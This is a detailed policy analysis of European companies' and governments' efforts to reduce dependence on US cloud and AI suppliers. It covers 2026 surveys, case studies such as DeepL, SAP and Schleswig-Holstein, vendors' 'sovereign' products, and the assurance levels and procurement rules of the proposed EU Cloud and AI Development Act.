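For *Europe's Race to Tech Readiness* (Kirschniak, Rulf and colleagues, 2026), the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the data company Statista interviewed 555 executives and senior managers by telephone between 1 April and 8 May. They spoke to 130 people in Germany, 60 each in France and Britain, 55 each in Austria, Switzerland and the Nordic countries, and 140 in Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Czech Republic. The companies had at least 500 employees in Germany, France and Britain, and at least 250 or 100 elsewhere, so the survey leaves out small firms.

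The interviewers asked which statements best described the company's investments in AI and technological sovereignty, and allowed two answers. Of all respondents, 74% called the investments a precaution, for example against geopolitical or regulatory risks, and 42% said they were meant to meet compliance requirements. Only 13% saw them as a direct driver of business performance.

In Germany, 43% said their company was already investing to reduce its dependence on non-European technology providers, and another 36% were planning to. The question covered almost any precaution. One executive described keeping the company's own encryption keys, another spreading work over several clouds, and a third replacing American and Asian programs with European ones. Only the third was clearly leaving a US supplier. Of the German companies that were investing or planning to, 64% expected to spend less than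 a fifth of their 2027 IT budget on these efforts.

BCG also asked German executives which region was their most important partner for AI and technology. North America led Europe by 42% to 40%, but the executives expected Europe to lead by 42% to 34% in future. This expected shift is better evidence of a change of suppliers than the investment figures, but it is only a forecast. In France, 40% expected their future partnerships to remain more closely tied to the US.

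With 130 interviews, the German percentages could easily be off by eight or nine points, and with 60, the French ones could be off by about 13. So chance may explain why more French executives (82%) than German ones (72%) considered sovereign European AI models important. BCG also sells advice on such projects, and in the report it urges companies to treat sovereignty as a long-term business capability. This doesn't suggest the answers are false, but it is a reason to be wary of high percentages from broad questions.

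The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, does not sell such services. It surveyed 5,600 German firms in July 2026, a month after the US government cut off foreign access to two leading models. European Cloud (2026), a website that reported the results, adds that firms taking action mostly chose cheap, gradual measures and rarely made large changes to their infrastructure.

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, published a cloud survey in June in *Deutsche Cloud* (Bitkom, 2026). Its members include German cloud providers and the German subsidiaries of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so its members' interests conflict. The consulting firm Lünendonk & Hossenfelder questioned 155 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in December 2025 and January 2026, according to heise online's *Cloud dependency*.

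| Survey | Concern | Plans and preferences | What companies had done or bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lünendonk, from heise online | 83% thought that a cloud provider might realistically shut off its services | | 57% had a strategy for changing provider |
| BCG, from Kirschniak and colleagues | 74% called investment in sovereignty a precaution | 36% of German companies planned to invest in reducing dependence | 43% of German companies were investing, in measures of many kinds |
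| Bitkom's cloud survey, from Bitkom | 85% thought Germany too dependent on US cloud providers, up from 78% a year earlier | 8% would prefer a US cloud | 71% bought from a US cloud |
| ifo, from European Cloud | 32% thought their dependence very risky | 42% of those aware of the risks planned no countermeasures | 88% used US cloud, software or AI services, and 31% depended on them strongly |

The widest gap is in Bitkom's cloud survey, where nearly nine times as many companies bought from US clouds as wanted to. Some may be locked in, and others may have found nothing as good. About four in ten said they would accept drawbacks for a German cloud.

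Companies seem slightly less willing to make sacrifices for German AI. Bitkom surveyed 603 companies with at least 20 employees by telephone in July and August. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026), 96% would like to use German AI, but 64% would accept no drawbacks, such as a higher price or fewer functions. Respondents could evidently choose several countries. The share that would like to use American AI fell from 51% to 41% in a year, while the share for French AI rose from 38% to 46%. Opinion has changed, but companies that want a German model to match GPT on quality and price will probably keep using GPT.

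Only a third of the firms in the ifo survey thought their dependence very risky, even though Washington had just shown that it could cut them off from a leading model. Many of them may use American software mainly for email and accounting, which the June order did not affect. BCG surveyed larger companies, which are more likely to answer to regulators and to have staff who can plan for such risks. This probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys.

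Companies that do start often find the work harder than they expected. BARC's *Data Sovereignty 2026* (2026), an online survey of 320 companies, found that 43% faced technical obstacles, up from 26% in 2025, and that 44% lacked staff. Software companies, including Actian and Exasol, sponsored the survey, but they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. IBM, which sells tools for controlling AI systems, placed only 7% of the companies in its worldwide survey at its most advanced level of control, according to Silicon Saxony's *IBM report highlights challenges for companies in EMEA*.

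The consulting firm Accenture, which itself sells sovereign AI services, estimated that on average 36% of European organisations' AI projects and data need a sovereign approach, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *European firms seek greater AI sovereignty*. By that estimate, an average company could keep almost two thirds of its AI work with American suppliers.

### The reasons companies give

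Companies give six main reasons for wanting to depend less on US suppliers: confidentiality, legal exposure, continuity, customers' demands, customisation and cost. The answers suggest roughly this order of importance, though none of these surveys compares all six.

Confidentiality and legal exposure come first, and managers often treat them as one problem. McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe’s AI adoption* draws on a July 2025 survey of more than 100 technology leaders in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Worries about data security kept 44% of them from using the public cloud (ordinary cloud services on shared machines), and a need to store data in a particular country or region kept 31% from using it. BCG's figures also suggest that the law matters a great deal, especially in France, where 55% gave compliance as a purpose of their investments.

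Continuity, meaning protection against a cut-off, probably ranks third. Most managers in the Lünendonk survey took the risk seriously, but far fewer had prepared for it, and McKinsey's questions were mostly about data. Continuity would probably rank higher in a survey taken after June 2026, and it may well have already ranked first for a court or an army.

There is less evidence about what customers demand. Several sellers advertise where they process data, so they evidently think customers care about it. Customisation seems to matter less as a reason to leave closed developers, partly because they also let customers adapt their models to some extent.

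Cost comes last among the reasons to leave US providers, and is more often a reason to stay. One executive told BCG that the company was gradually replacing important software licences with programs it runs on its own machines, so that nobody overseas could decide its prices. That executive was worried about future prices, but for most companies self-hosting is not cheaper today.

The right answer also varies by system within a company. In McKinsey's survey, the most popular choice was a European public cloud for websites (54%), a service certified as sovereign for core operations (44%), and the company's own machines or a private cloud for product development (42%). These preferences are sensible because a leaked product design does more damage than an hour of website downtime.

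McKinsey also estimates that Europe could gain €480 billion a year by 2030 with fast AI adoption and high technological sovereignty. Fast adoption with little sovereignty would bring about €375 billion, and slow adoption with high sovereignty only about €100 billion. These are scenarios from a firm that sells consulting, so the exact sums are unreliable. But if they are roughly right, a company that delays using AI until it can do so independently will lose more than it gains.

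### Closed and open models in use

Usage figures point more clearly to American closed models. In September 2026 Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) reported that US providers were extending their lead in German companies. Only 2% of companies used DeepSeek and 1% used Alibaba's Qwen models, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Modelle aus China?* (2026). The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so German companies were hardly using the models that come closest to replacing GPT or Claude.

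The German market is growing so fast that US suppliers can become less popular with buyers and still sell more. Bitkom's *28,7 Milliarden Euro für KI* (2026) forecasts that Germans will spend €28.7 billion on AI in 2026, 48% more than in 2025. It also forecasts that spending on generative AI will double to €11.5 billion. Bitkom does not divide these sums between closed and open-weight models.

American data do separate open-weight from closed models. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed about 500 US business decision-makers in 2025 and put the open-weight share of companies' language-model use at 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it profits when companies believe that closed models are winning. By contrast, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, reported that open-weight models handled about a third of its tokens in late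 2025.

Both could be right because they describe different customers. OpenRouter's users are largely programmers and small firms who watch prices and switch models easily. Large companies sign contracts with a few suppliers and often use whatever their cloud provider or office software includes. Europe's banks and hospitals probably resemble Menlo's companies more than OpenRouter's programmers, though some European companies have stronger legal reasons to choose open weights.

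Spending figures also understate Europe's use of open-weight models. When a company downloads a free model, there is no sale to count, and its spending on GPUs and engineers appears under other headings. OpenRouter's data leave out these private installations too. Even so, these figures don't show a general move away from closed models.

Part of the reason is that European clouds had few strong open-weight models to sell in June 2026, although buying one from a European host would suit many firms with moderate use. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) found that most European clouds offered older, smaller or compressed models. The largest at the German company IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, which was nearly two years old. Scaleway had the best selection, including a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025.

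A European host that wants to offer the newest large model has to reserve expensive GPUs and hope that customers come. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run less risk because they already have customers and can use idle GPUs themselves. European hosts therefore choose smaller models, and customers who want the best models go elsewhere. Kaltheuner and Saari work with the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on that criticism.

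Mistral had the most success selling a European alternative. Its annual recurring revenue reached $400 million by February 2026, according to Sacra's *From Infrastructure to Intelligence Sovereignty*, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Companies usually calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying the latest month's subscription and contract income by twelve.

Sacra, a market-research firm, attributes Mistral's position to private and on-premise installations for governments and industrial companies. The French armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral and runs the company's models on French infrastructure. The shipping company CMA CGM promised Mistral €100 million over five years. ASML is both a customer and Mistral's largest shareholder, so its purchases are slightly weaker evidence of Mistral's appeal to ordinary buyers.

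Mistral's revenue grew twentyfold in a year, which shows that some organisations will pay for a supplier under European law, but it is still small. On a comparable measure, Anthropic reported $14 billion in the same month, 35 times as much. Even if all of Mistral's revenue had come from Germany, it would have amounted to about 3% of the country's spending on generative AI in 2026. Some of Mistral's sales also go through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which offer its models in their clouds.

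### DeepL and SAP

DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trained its own models at a data centre in Sweden and processed customers' text on its own servers in Germany and Iceland. It made this a main selling point for customers who worried about privacy. In April 2026 it told its paying customers that it was forming a partnership with the American provider Amazon Web Services and would no longer process data only on its own servers, which many people saw as a betrayal.

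Kaltheuner and Saari think DeepL had little choice. Its large customers want the same service worldwide, and DeepL was moving into live voice translation, which is delayed if the speech has to travel from Singapore to Sweden and back. Building data centres on several continents would have meant borrowing heavily shortly before a planned stock-market listing. Amazon also runs an online marketplace where companies can add DeepL to the cloud services they already buy.

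These are inferences about DeepL's motives, but they fit its business well. They apply less well to customers who only need translations within Europe. Those customers gain little from Amazon's worldwide network, and their text may come within reach of the CLOUD Act when it passes through Amazon's machines. DeepL has given up some control over confidentiality and continuity, but it still owns its models, so Amazon can't change them and DeepL could in principle move them to another host.

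In September 2025 SAP, Germany's largest software company, announced OpenAI for Germany, a service meant to let public employees use OpenAI's models from 2026. The service runs on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that operates Microsoft's Azure technology in German data centres. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI.

A local company controls the machines, as in the hospital's arrangement (b), so an official in Hanover is much better protected against an American data request than with ordinary ChatGPT. But Microsoft supplies the cloud software and its updates, OpenAI decides which model the official gets, and the US government could forbid exports of the software or the model. Kaltheuner and Saari put "sovereign" in quotation marks when they describe this arrangement, which seems fair given the risk of a cut-off but too harsh given the protection of confidentiality.

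SAP had commercial reasons to work with OpenAI, whose models many officials already knew from using them at home. SAP also agreed to work with Mistral on AI for the French and German administrations. A public body that bought both OpenAI's and Mistral's models could use one as a fallback for the other.

### Organisations that did move

The clearest completed move in Europe involved office software. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which has about 30,000 employees, finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to the open-source programs Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. By December it had replaced Microsoft Office with LibreOffice on almost 80% of its computers outside the tax administration. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million completing the change.

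The savings are the government's own estimate. Staff complained that the change caused interruptions and late emails, and the minister in charge apologised. But Schleswig-Holstein can now read and send its mail whatever Microsoft or the US government decides. It could make the change because good alternatives to Microsoft's email and word-processing software have existed for decades.

The French government is making a similar change that includes some AI. In January 2026 it announced that its own video-call service, Visio, would replace Microsoft Teams, Zoom and similar products throughout the state administration by 2027. About 40,000 people already used Visio regularly, and the government was extending it to 200,000. Visio runs in a SecNumCloud-qualified French cloud, and software from a French start-up identifies the speakers in meeting transcripts. The government estimates that it will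 save €1 million a year for every 100,000 users who leave paid services. This is a more promising approach to AI than trying to replace ChatGPT, because transcribing a meeting is a narrow task that a modest model does well.

Banks have gone further with language models. In June 2025 BNP Paribas opened an internal platform that lets its business units use open-weight models and Mistral's models on dedicated GPUs in its own data centres. HSBC signed a multi-year agreement with Mistral in December 2025 and planned to run the models itself. Both banks named uses such as document analysis and internal assistants, but announced more intentions than measured results. HSBC also kept its American cloud suppliers, which is reasonable for a bank because it can run its most confidential work on its own machines without giving up anything else.

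Meinhardt and colleagues mention that the European Central Bank (ECB) chose the French company OVHcloud as sovereign cloud provider for the digital euro project. The order matters because a payment system for the whole euro area has to keep working during a dispute with Washington. Choosing a European supplier for a new system like this one is much easier than leaving an American supplier later, because the ECB had nothing to move. Nobody uses the digital euro yet, so the ECB has no results to report.

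Each of these organisations was replacing a mature product, had the money and staff of a large bank, or was building something new. A company with 500 employees that already relies on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for its daily work probably has none of these advantages.

### What suppliers call sovereign

Companies that can't or won't leave their American suppliers can buy a "sovereign" product from them. Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were selling under that name, along with a less systematic selection of smaller firms. They considered how far each product increased the customer's control over operations and how far it reduced dependence on foreign suppliers.

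The review draws mainly on the companies' own announcements, supplemented by news reports, and covers only projects that suppliers presented as sovereign or that belonged to certain named programmes. It included no tests of the services, so it is a good guide to what suppliers promise but a weaker one to how well the products work. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to the Stanford institute that published it, and one of its authors consults for Google. These ties are not a strong reason to distrust the review, because it is fairly critical of all four companies.

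| Supplier | Main layer | What the customer gains | What stays with the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and data centres | Computing at home, often run by the national telephone company, with tools and open-weight models for building its own AI | Design and supply of the chips, and software that is costly to rewrite for other chips |
| Microsoft and Google | Cloud | Local data processing and, in the stronger versions, a local operator or a disconnected system | The cloud technology and its updates |
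| Amazon | Cloud | A separate European cloud that EU residents operate | Ownership as well as the technology |
| OpenAI | Models | Local hosting in some countries, and versions adapted to local languages and public services | The weights, which the customer can't inspect or retrain independently |

Nvidia had the largest of these businesses. By June 2026 it had led or supported "AI factories", its name for ready-made computing centres, in 25 countries. Sales to customers seeking sovereign AI reportedly came to about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, three times what the company had forecast for 2024. In late 2025 it launched a cloud for industry with Deutsche Telekom. A German manufacturer that uses this cloud avoids Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but becomes more dependent on Nvidia.

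OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under way, about half of them linked to its Stargate data-centre programme and six devoted to education. Meinhardt and colleagues think a partner country risks becoming tied to US interests, because OpenAI coordinates the initiative with the US government. Data centres built for Stargate are also likely to serve only OpenAI's models, which would make it harder for the country to switch to another developer.

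The review concludes that such products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on these companies. It reaches a similar view of smaller suppliers. OVHcloud and STACKIT, the cloud business of Lidl's parent group, are European-owned, and the French company SiPearl designs processors, but all the smaller companies in the review still relied on something foreign, such as Nvidia's chips, TSMC's factories or another developer's model. In the spring of 2026 Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a national language model, agreed to join the Canadian company Cohere. That would be a setback if sovereignty means German ownership, but welcome if it means having another supplier outside the US.

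Reconfiguring a dependence can make it much better, although critics accuse the hyperscalers of "sovereignty washing". A French hospital that moves from ordinary Azure to Bleu still depends on Microsoft's technology, but an American court would find it much harder to get at its patients' records. The label becomes a problem when a seller uses "sovereign" both for the mildest product, in which the hyperscaler owns and runs everything, and for a system with no outside connection. A buyer should ask which of the four powers the product takes away from the supplier, and get the answer in the contract.

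OpenAI argues that most countries can't realistically have an independent model, so they should seek the access that best suits their needs. Microsoft emphasises that customers can keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw its access to their data at any time. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026 and says it could keep running without any connection to the rest of Amazon's network. In an emergency, Amazon's staff in the EU could use a copy of the source code.

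OpenAI is probably right about the strongest models, but Washington can take away access to them. Microsoft's keys protect stored files better than text that a model is processing. Amazon's offer is the most relevant to a cut-off, since engineers with the code could keep a service running for some time. But they would still work for an American-owned company, and a US order might forbid them to keep it running.

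Some of the customers who most fear being cut off have still chosen American technology, but isolated from its supplier. In May 2025 BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs in BWI's own data centres with no connection to Google, so Google can't switch it off remotely or read its data. Google's Gemini models can also run in this kind of installation, so an army can have a closed American model on its own premises. It would still need Google for new versions of the software and the model, which somebody would have to bring in physically.

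## June to November 2026: The proposed EU law and other plans to restrict foreign providers

Before June 2026, suppliers could largely decide for themselves which services to call sovereign. On 3 June the European Commission proposed four official grades that public buyers would have to use instead. The grades are the most disputed part of the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission presented with a new chips law and an open-source software strategy. CADA is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments vote, can change it and must both approve it before it becomes law.

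Much of CADA is about building capacity. Each member state with data centres under construction would have to designate at least one zone for them. Permits in these zones could take no more than 12 months, according to Inside Global Tech. Groups of at least three member states could pool computing time to develop a frontier model, and the EU would at least match their contribution if its supercomputers had room. Public bodies could lend each other idle machines, and the Commission could buy cloud and AI services on behalf of national authorities. But most of the argument is about the rules on which cloud services public bodies may buy.

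### Who would have to comply

The buying rules in the European Commission's text would require ministries, town halls, public hospitals and the EU's own institutions to use cloud services of at least level 1, the lowest "Union assurance level". Bodies whose work helps to preserve "public order" would need level 2, 3 or 4.

National governments would decide which activities need which level. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, each government would assess the risks in critical sectors such as energy, health and transport, and in defence, justice, policing and border control. It would have to consider how sensitive the data are, and what would happen if a foreign state read them or interrupted the service. The Commission would prescribe the method. If it thought a government had chosen the wrong level, it could set the level itself, subject to a vote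 by national officials.

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* stresses that member states would still carry out the assessments themselves. Two countries could therefore grade the same kind of hospital differently. According to Inside Global Tech, such differences are likely, and public bodies may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

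A body whose service fell below the required level would have at most 12 months to switch to another service, which is very little time to move a large system such as France's health-data platform.

A buyer could disregard the levels if no recognised service was an adequate alternative, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The Commission doesn't define "disproportionately", so a reluctant buyer could try to use the price difference between sovereign and ordinary clouds as an excuse.

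Private companies would not have to use any of the levels. Banks, energy companies and others in the most critical sectors could choose to carry out similar assessments. The Commission could later make the assessments compulsory for some of them and prescribe measures to reduce the risks. It would do this by delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The insurer in the earlier example would be unaffected, because insurance isn't on the list of critical sectors.

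### What each level tests

The European Commission sets out the tests in an annex. At every level, the provider must have a company in the EU and keep customers' data there, though below level 4 a public body can explicitly ask for something else. From level 2 up, nobody may use data the service generates to train an AI system that a foreign company operates.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
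|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |
| Foreign owner | Allowed | Allowed if the provider shows that neither the owner nor a foreign state can read the data or disrupt the service | Forbidden, unless the owner is from a recognised country | Forbidden |
| Staff | Technical support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
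| Foreign software | No special rule | Allowed with code audits, blocks on remote interference and a plan for replacing it | As for level 2 | Forbidden if a foreign company controls its development |
| Security certificate | None, but state-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

The certificates in the last row are supposed to come from the EU's long-delayed cloud certification scheme. Until the scheme exists, providers could use national certificates.

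Level 1 would be easy for American companies to meet, because they already have subsidiaries and data centres in Europe. It would probably exclude Chinese cloud providers such as Alibaba and Huawei, although the Commission doesn't mention China. A foreign-owned provider would have to guarantee that its home country has no law requiring it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within 48 hours.

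More business depends on whether Amazon could reach level 2 than on any other question of interpretation. A foreign-owned provider would have to show that its measures prevent its home government from accessing customers' data, interrupting the service or making the provider apply foreign sanctions. On a strict reading, no American-owned company could pass. Microsoft's legal director in France had told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that the US government would not access customers' data, and a US company can't promise to disobey a US order. The European Commission writes that the tailored versions of their services that providers have launched do not solve the problem of foreign law.

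But the drafters presumably meant some American-owned services to pass level 2. Chinese-owned services would mostly have failed at level 1 already, so the level 2 rules for foreign owners would otherwise have little purpose. An American service might qualify, for example, if the customer holds the encryption keys and a separate European staff can keep the system running. These conditions would be easier to demonstrate for an archive than for a language model.

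The provider would choose and pay an auditor to make the first decision, though the fee could not depend on the result. The authority in the country where the provider has its main EU establishment would then review the evidence. For Microsoft and Google, that would probably be Ireland, which opposed ownership rules in the certification scheme. Other countries would have 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle a dispute.

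At level 3, the provider and its subcontractors must be free of foreign control, which EU law defines as the ability to decisively influence a company. Unlike France's SecNumCloud, CADA has no fixed limit on foreign shareholdings. Auditors would look at every owner with 5% or more, vetoes and board seats, and commercial and financial ties. A European start-up part-owned by an American investment fund might qualify, but it would have to show that the fund can't block important decisions.

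S3NS, which runs Google's technology under French control, looks like the kind of service level 3 is meant for. This level allows foreign software if auditors can examine the code of the parts that matter for security, and if the provider has a plan for replacing the software if the vendor fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. However, all the staff involved must be EU citizens, so even long-term residents without EU citizenship couldn't work on the service.

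S3NS would fail level 4 because Google controls the development of S3NS's software. The European Commission leaves hardware out of the tests, so a level 4 cloud could run on Nvidia chips. This avoids the problem in the Commission's own cloud purchase, where foreign chips prevent providers from getting the top grade. But Nvidia's chips need software that Nvidia develops and mostly keeps proprietary. Read literally, the level 4 rule would exclude that software and therefore nearly every AI service in Europe. It could also exclude open-source programs developed mostly by American companies, though an auditor could reasonably be more lenient with these because anyone may copy them and continue their development.

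Few services would have to meet requirements this strict. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, cites a Commission estimate that about 10% of public-sector uses require the highest levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1%.

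### Which countries could be exempt

The exception at level 3 is for companies from countries that the Commission has recognised. To be recognised, according to the Commission, a country would need an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, and it could have no laws that give it improper access to other data. It also could not have measures that compel providers to disrupt a service, force them to apply sanctions that EU or national law doesn't accept, or impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. Its cloud market and public contracts would have to be open to European companies. The annex refers to the wrong article for this exception, one of several signs that the Commission finished the text in a hurry.

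The United States would almost certainly fail. The EU's adequacy decision for the US covers only companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data stored in Europe, and American companies must comply with US sanctions. Nine days after the proposal, the US government suspended foreign access to two leading AI models, which makes it hard to argue that the country has no measures to impede the supply of technology.

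The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and Britain while preparing them, so these countries are likely candidates for recognition. But all three have their own sanctions laws, and a strict reading of the conditions could exclude them too. In practice the Commission would probably consider how far a country's sanctions differ from the EU's. Even after recognition, each provider would have to pass much the same tests on access and disruption as at level 2.

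### How CADA would treat a closed model

CADA would cover a public body's use of a closed model over the internet, but not the model itself. The European Commission takes its definition of a cloud service from EU cybersecurity law. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the definition includes on-demand access to an AI system that someone else hosts and operates, but excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model". An official who uses ChatGPT is therefore using a cloud service, and OpenAI would need a grade for that service but not for the GPT model behind it.

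The difference matters for the three ways in which the hospital could run its text assistant. Suppose that the hospital is public.

If the hospital used a US closed model over the internet, the developer would need an EU company, servers in the EU and a level 1 statement. If the government put the hospital's work at level 2, the developer would also have to convince an auditor that the US can neither read patients' data nor interrupt the service. If the hospital used the same model in a cloud with European owners, the service might well reach level 3, even though an American company owned the weights. If the hospital ran Llama on its own server, the levels wouldn't apply, because it wouldn't be buying a cloud service.

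CADA would thus considerably limit the power to read data and somewhat limit the power to stop a service, but it would not affect the developer's power to change the model. A French-owned host with a level 3 grade could also lose overnight the right to offer its American model, because the grade covers how the host delivers the model, not whether the developer continues to supply it.

Auditors could close this gap by treating a model as software. From level 2 upwards, providers need a plan for replacing foreign software if a foreign government restricts it, so the host would have to have a substitute ready. The recital weighs against this reading, but recitals only help courts to interpret the articles, and the annex covers software in general. The Parliament and the Council could settle the question in one sentence, and the events of June give them a good reason to do so.

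None of this restricts closed models as such. No level requires a developer to publish its model's weights, and neither does the AI Act, although it exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork. The French Senate's bill on sensitive public data concerns exposure to foreign law, so it would restrict an open-weight model in an American-owned cloud more than a closed model in a French one.

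The Commission's "open source first" principle is the nearest thing to a rule against closed technology. Governments would have to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components when they build their cloud and AI systems, taking account of functions, security and total cost. The plan that the Commission's internal reviewers saw in April was stronger, and would have required buyers to assess whether open-source products were at least as good as proprietary ones. A recital still mentions a duty to make such assessments, but the articles do not contain it.

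An open-weight model might benefit from the principle if its licence counts as open source. Mistral Large 3, with its Apache licence, would have a much better claim than Llama 4.

### Fifteen points out of 120

The model's origin does count in another part of CADA. When public bodies buy "innovative" cloud services or AI systems, a term the Commission doesn't define, they would have to award points for what each bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI industry. They would look at whether the bidder uses software, models and other technology developed in the EU, uses hardware designed or made there, and strengthens security of supply through its innovation. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that this would apply whatever the contract's value.

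The European Commission suggests giving this European added value at most 15 of 120 points, or 12.5%. This limit appears only in a recital, which says that buyers "could consider" it. The article requires the criteria to be "ancillary and not decisive".

Suppose that a European and a foreign company compete for a contract, with 105 points for price and quality and 15 for added value:

European bid: 80 + 14 = 94

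Foreign bid: 90 + 2 = 92

The European bid wins although it is 10 points worse on price and quality. So the criterion can be decisive in the ordinary sense, as any scored criterion can in a close contest. "Not decisive" presumably means that European added value can't make up for a large deficit. A bid that gets 15 points for it against a rival's none can overcome a deficit of 14 points but not of 16.

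Suppose that 50 of the 105 points are for price, that the cheapest bid gets all 50, and that a bid costing twice as much gets 25. If the two bids are equally good in other respects, a 12-point lead on added value would let the European company charge almost 32% more than its rival and still win. The extra cost of SecNumCloud-qualified services is 25% to 40%, so the higher price would cover it for some services but not all.

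The example is also pessimistic in giving the foreign bidder two points. Ownership isn't one of the criteria, so Microsoft could earn points by using technology from a European laboratory, while a German host running Llama on Nvidia chips could lose some. If the foreign bidder earned five points for added value, it would win by 95 to 94. Inside Global Tech says the rule could encourage global companies to do more of their work in Europe, which may be its most useful effect.

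### The impact assessment and its reviewers

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives two reasons for acting: Europe has too few data centres and depends too much on foreign cloud companies. The EU had about 12.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than it needed. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland had 65% of that capacity. The EU had 20% of the world's capacity and the US 42%, although their economies are similar in size.

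European companies spent around €70 billion on cloud services in 2022, and the Commission expects the market to exceed €200 billion by 2028. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the market. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each. European providers' combined share halved between 2017 and 2022, then stopped falling.

The Commission's explanation of how this happened supports its case for using public contracts. American providers grew early, helped by US government orders such as the Central Intelligence Agency's $600 million contract with Amazon in 2013. They then entered Europe with a wide range of services when demand was only beginning. This history is probably right, but it is less clear that government orders would have the same effect now, since European providers would have to catch up with established competitors that invest far more.

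The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that the benefits of the chosen measures exceed the costs, but gives no total for either. The Commission expects most of the costs to be one-off, as public bodies adapt their systems and providers learn the rules. It expects several of the benefits to recur. Public bodies would save money through joint purchasing, shared machines and open-source software, and providers would need only one audit for the whole EU.

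The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, was much harder to convince. Its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains three opinions.

The Board's opinion, in January 2026, was negative. It objected that the officials had not defined "sovereign solutions" or "EU-made", or properly explained why European providers had lost market share. It called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". It also questioned how small European clouds would become so much more energy-efficient, and how European research projects would outdo the hyperscalers' own efforts.

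The officials sent a revised version in February, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected that too. It found that the estimate of the costs of changing providers was incomplete, that the benefits seemed overestimated, and that the officials had not shown that the measures were proportionate. The officials had admitted that some assumptions were arbitrary, including how much market share European providers would gain and how much more sovereign services would cost, and these assumptions seemed to drive the results. The Board also wanted a sound estimate of how many organisations the compulsory rules would affect, and a list of the sovereign services that European providers did not yet offer.

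A second negative opinion is normally final, and a proposal then needs political backing to proceed. CADA went back to the Board on 30 April and received a positive third opinion on 8 May. The Board still asked for the totals to include the costs of moving data and adapting software, and for a better justification of the percentages of public services that would need each level. Those percentages include the 10% that people now quote to show how limited the act is.

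The Board's objections are a good reason to give little weight to the claim that CADA would pay for itself. The Board asked three times for a fuller account of the cost of changing providers, which a town or a hospital would notice first. The objections don't show that CADA is a bad idea, because much of its value lies in protection against rare events, such as a foreign government stopping a service, and that benefit is hard to quantify.

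### Other plans, by what they would restrict

CADA is one of several European plans that people describe as restrictions on American AI. They restrict quite different things.

| Target | Proposer and plan | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ownership | European Commission: levels 3 and 4 of CADA, for the most sensitive public services | Proposed |
| Foreign ownership | France, with Italy and Spain: ownership rules in the EU's cloud certificate | Dropped from the draft of March 2024 |
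| Foreign ownership | France and Germany: a European or trusted headquarters as a criterion of sovereignty | Joint criteria without legal force |
| Exposure to foreign law | French Senate: protection for sensitive public data in the cloud | Bill, amended in committee |
| Closed source | European Commission: "open source first" in CADA | Proposed, as encouragement only |
| Use by private operators of critical services | European Commission: the power in CADA to require assessments and measures | Proposed, with no sectors named |
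| Use by private operators of critical services | Nextcloud and the European Digital SME Alliance: a wider duty for the private sector | Demands by companies and their lobby |

EuroStack's proposed purchasing rule is close to the first group, though its supporters care more about winning orders for European suppliers than about excluding foreign ones. The European Parliament's January 2026 resolution on technological sovereignty is broader. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026), it calls for an industrial policy covering the whole digital value chain.

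Two other EU measures affect private buyers more directly than CADA does. The Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act deals with high-risk suppliers in the supply chains of critical services. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* describes it as a complement to CADA that also covers non-technical risks. In November 2025 the Commission also began to investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Gatekeepers have to treat customers and competitors more fairly, whatever their nationality. These obligations could be more useful than the assurance levels to a company that wants to be able to leave its American provider.

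### Protectionism, or too little protection

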